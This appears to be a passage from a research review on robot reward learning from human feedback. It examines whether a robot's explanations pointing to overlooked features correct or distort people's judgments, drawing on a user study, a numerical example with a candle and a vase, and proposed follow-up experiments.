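The study had a small sample but found large effects on the learned reward, and it is the best direct evidence from people for any of these remedies. But participants did not significantly prefer one combination over the others (p = 0.231). The researchers gave the robot the correct list of overlooked features, so the study did not test the effect of an incorrect list. In simulation, a robot that wrongly listed a well-taught feature as overlooked had a worse starting point, because it discarded correct information.

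Explanations could also limit the robot's performance in simulation. When the robot used them without the corrected belief, it levelled off below the standard method. The simulated person judged only the named features, so the answers contained no information about how to weigh those features against the others.

### Correcting answers or distorting them

Telling a person to look at something can correct their answer. If the robot points out the elbow, the person can judge the contact and still say that they don't mind it. But if the robot tells them to judge only the elbow, they have to ignore other things they care about.

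Asking the person to focus on one feature can also create a new error if they don't do so. Suppose trajectory A keeps the robot's elbow one unit further from the candle than trajectory B does, but places the vase one unit less accurately. The person gives distance from the candle a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 2, so B is better by 1 overall. The robot asks them to focus on the candle and assumes they will ignore the vase. If they weigh both anyway, they pick B 73% of the time at β = 1. When they pick B, the robot wrongly concludes that they want the elbow close to the candle.

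This could easily happen with real people. One participant in *Asking Smarter Questions* was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally. The researchers suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but have not tested this with people.

Nor does a better fit to the user model guarantee a better learned reward, as the partial return group in the delivery game showed.

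*Asking Smarter Questions* can't show whether explanations distort what people want, because participants were given the task's four goals in advance. An explanation that drew attention to the laptop could only remind them of a goal they already had. At home, the same explanation might make someone care more about the laptop than they otherwise would. To test this, researchers could let people set their own goals, give explanations to only half of them, and later ask everyone to judge the robot's behaviour without an explanation.
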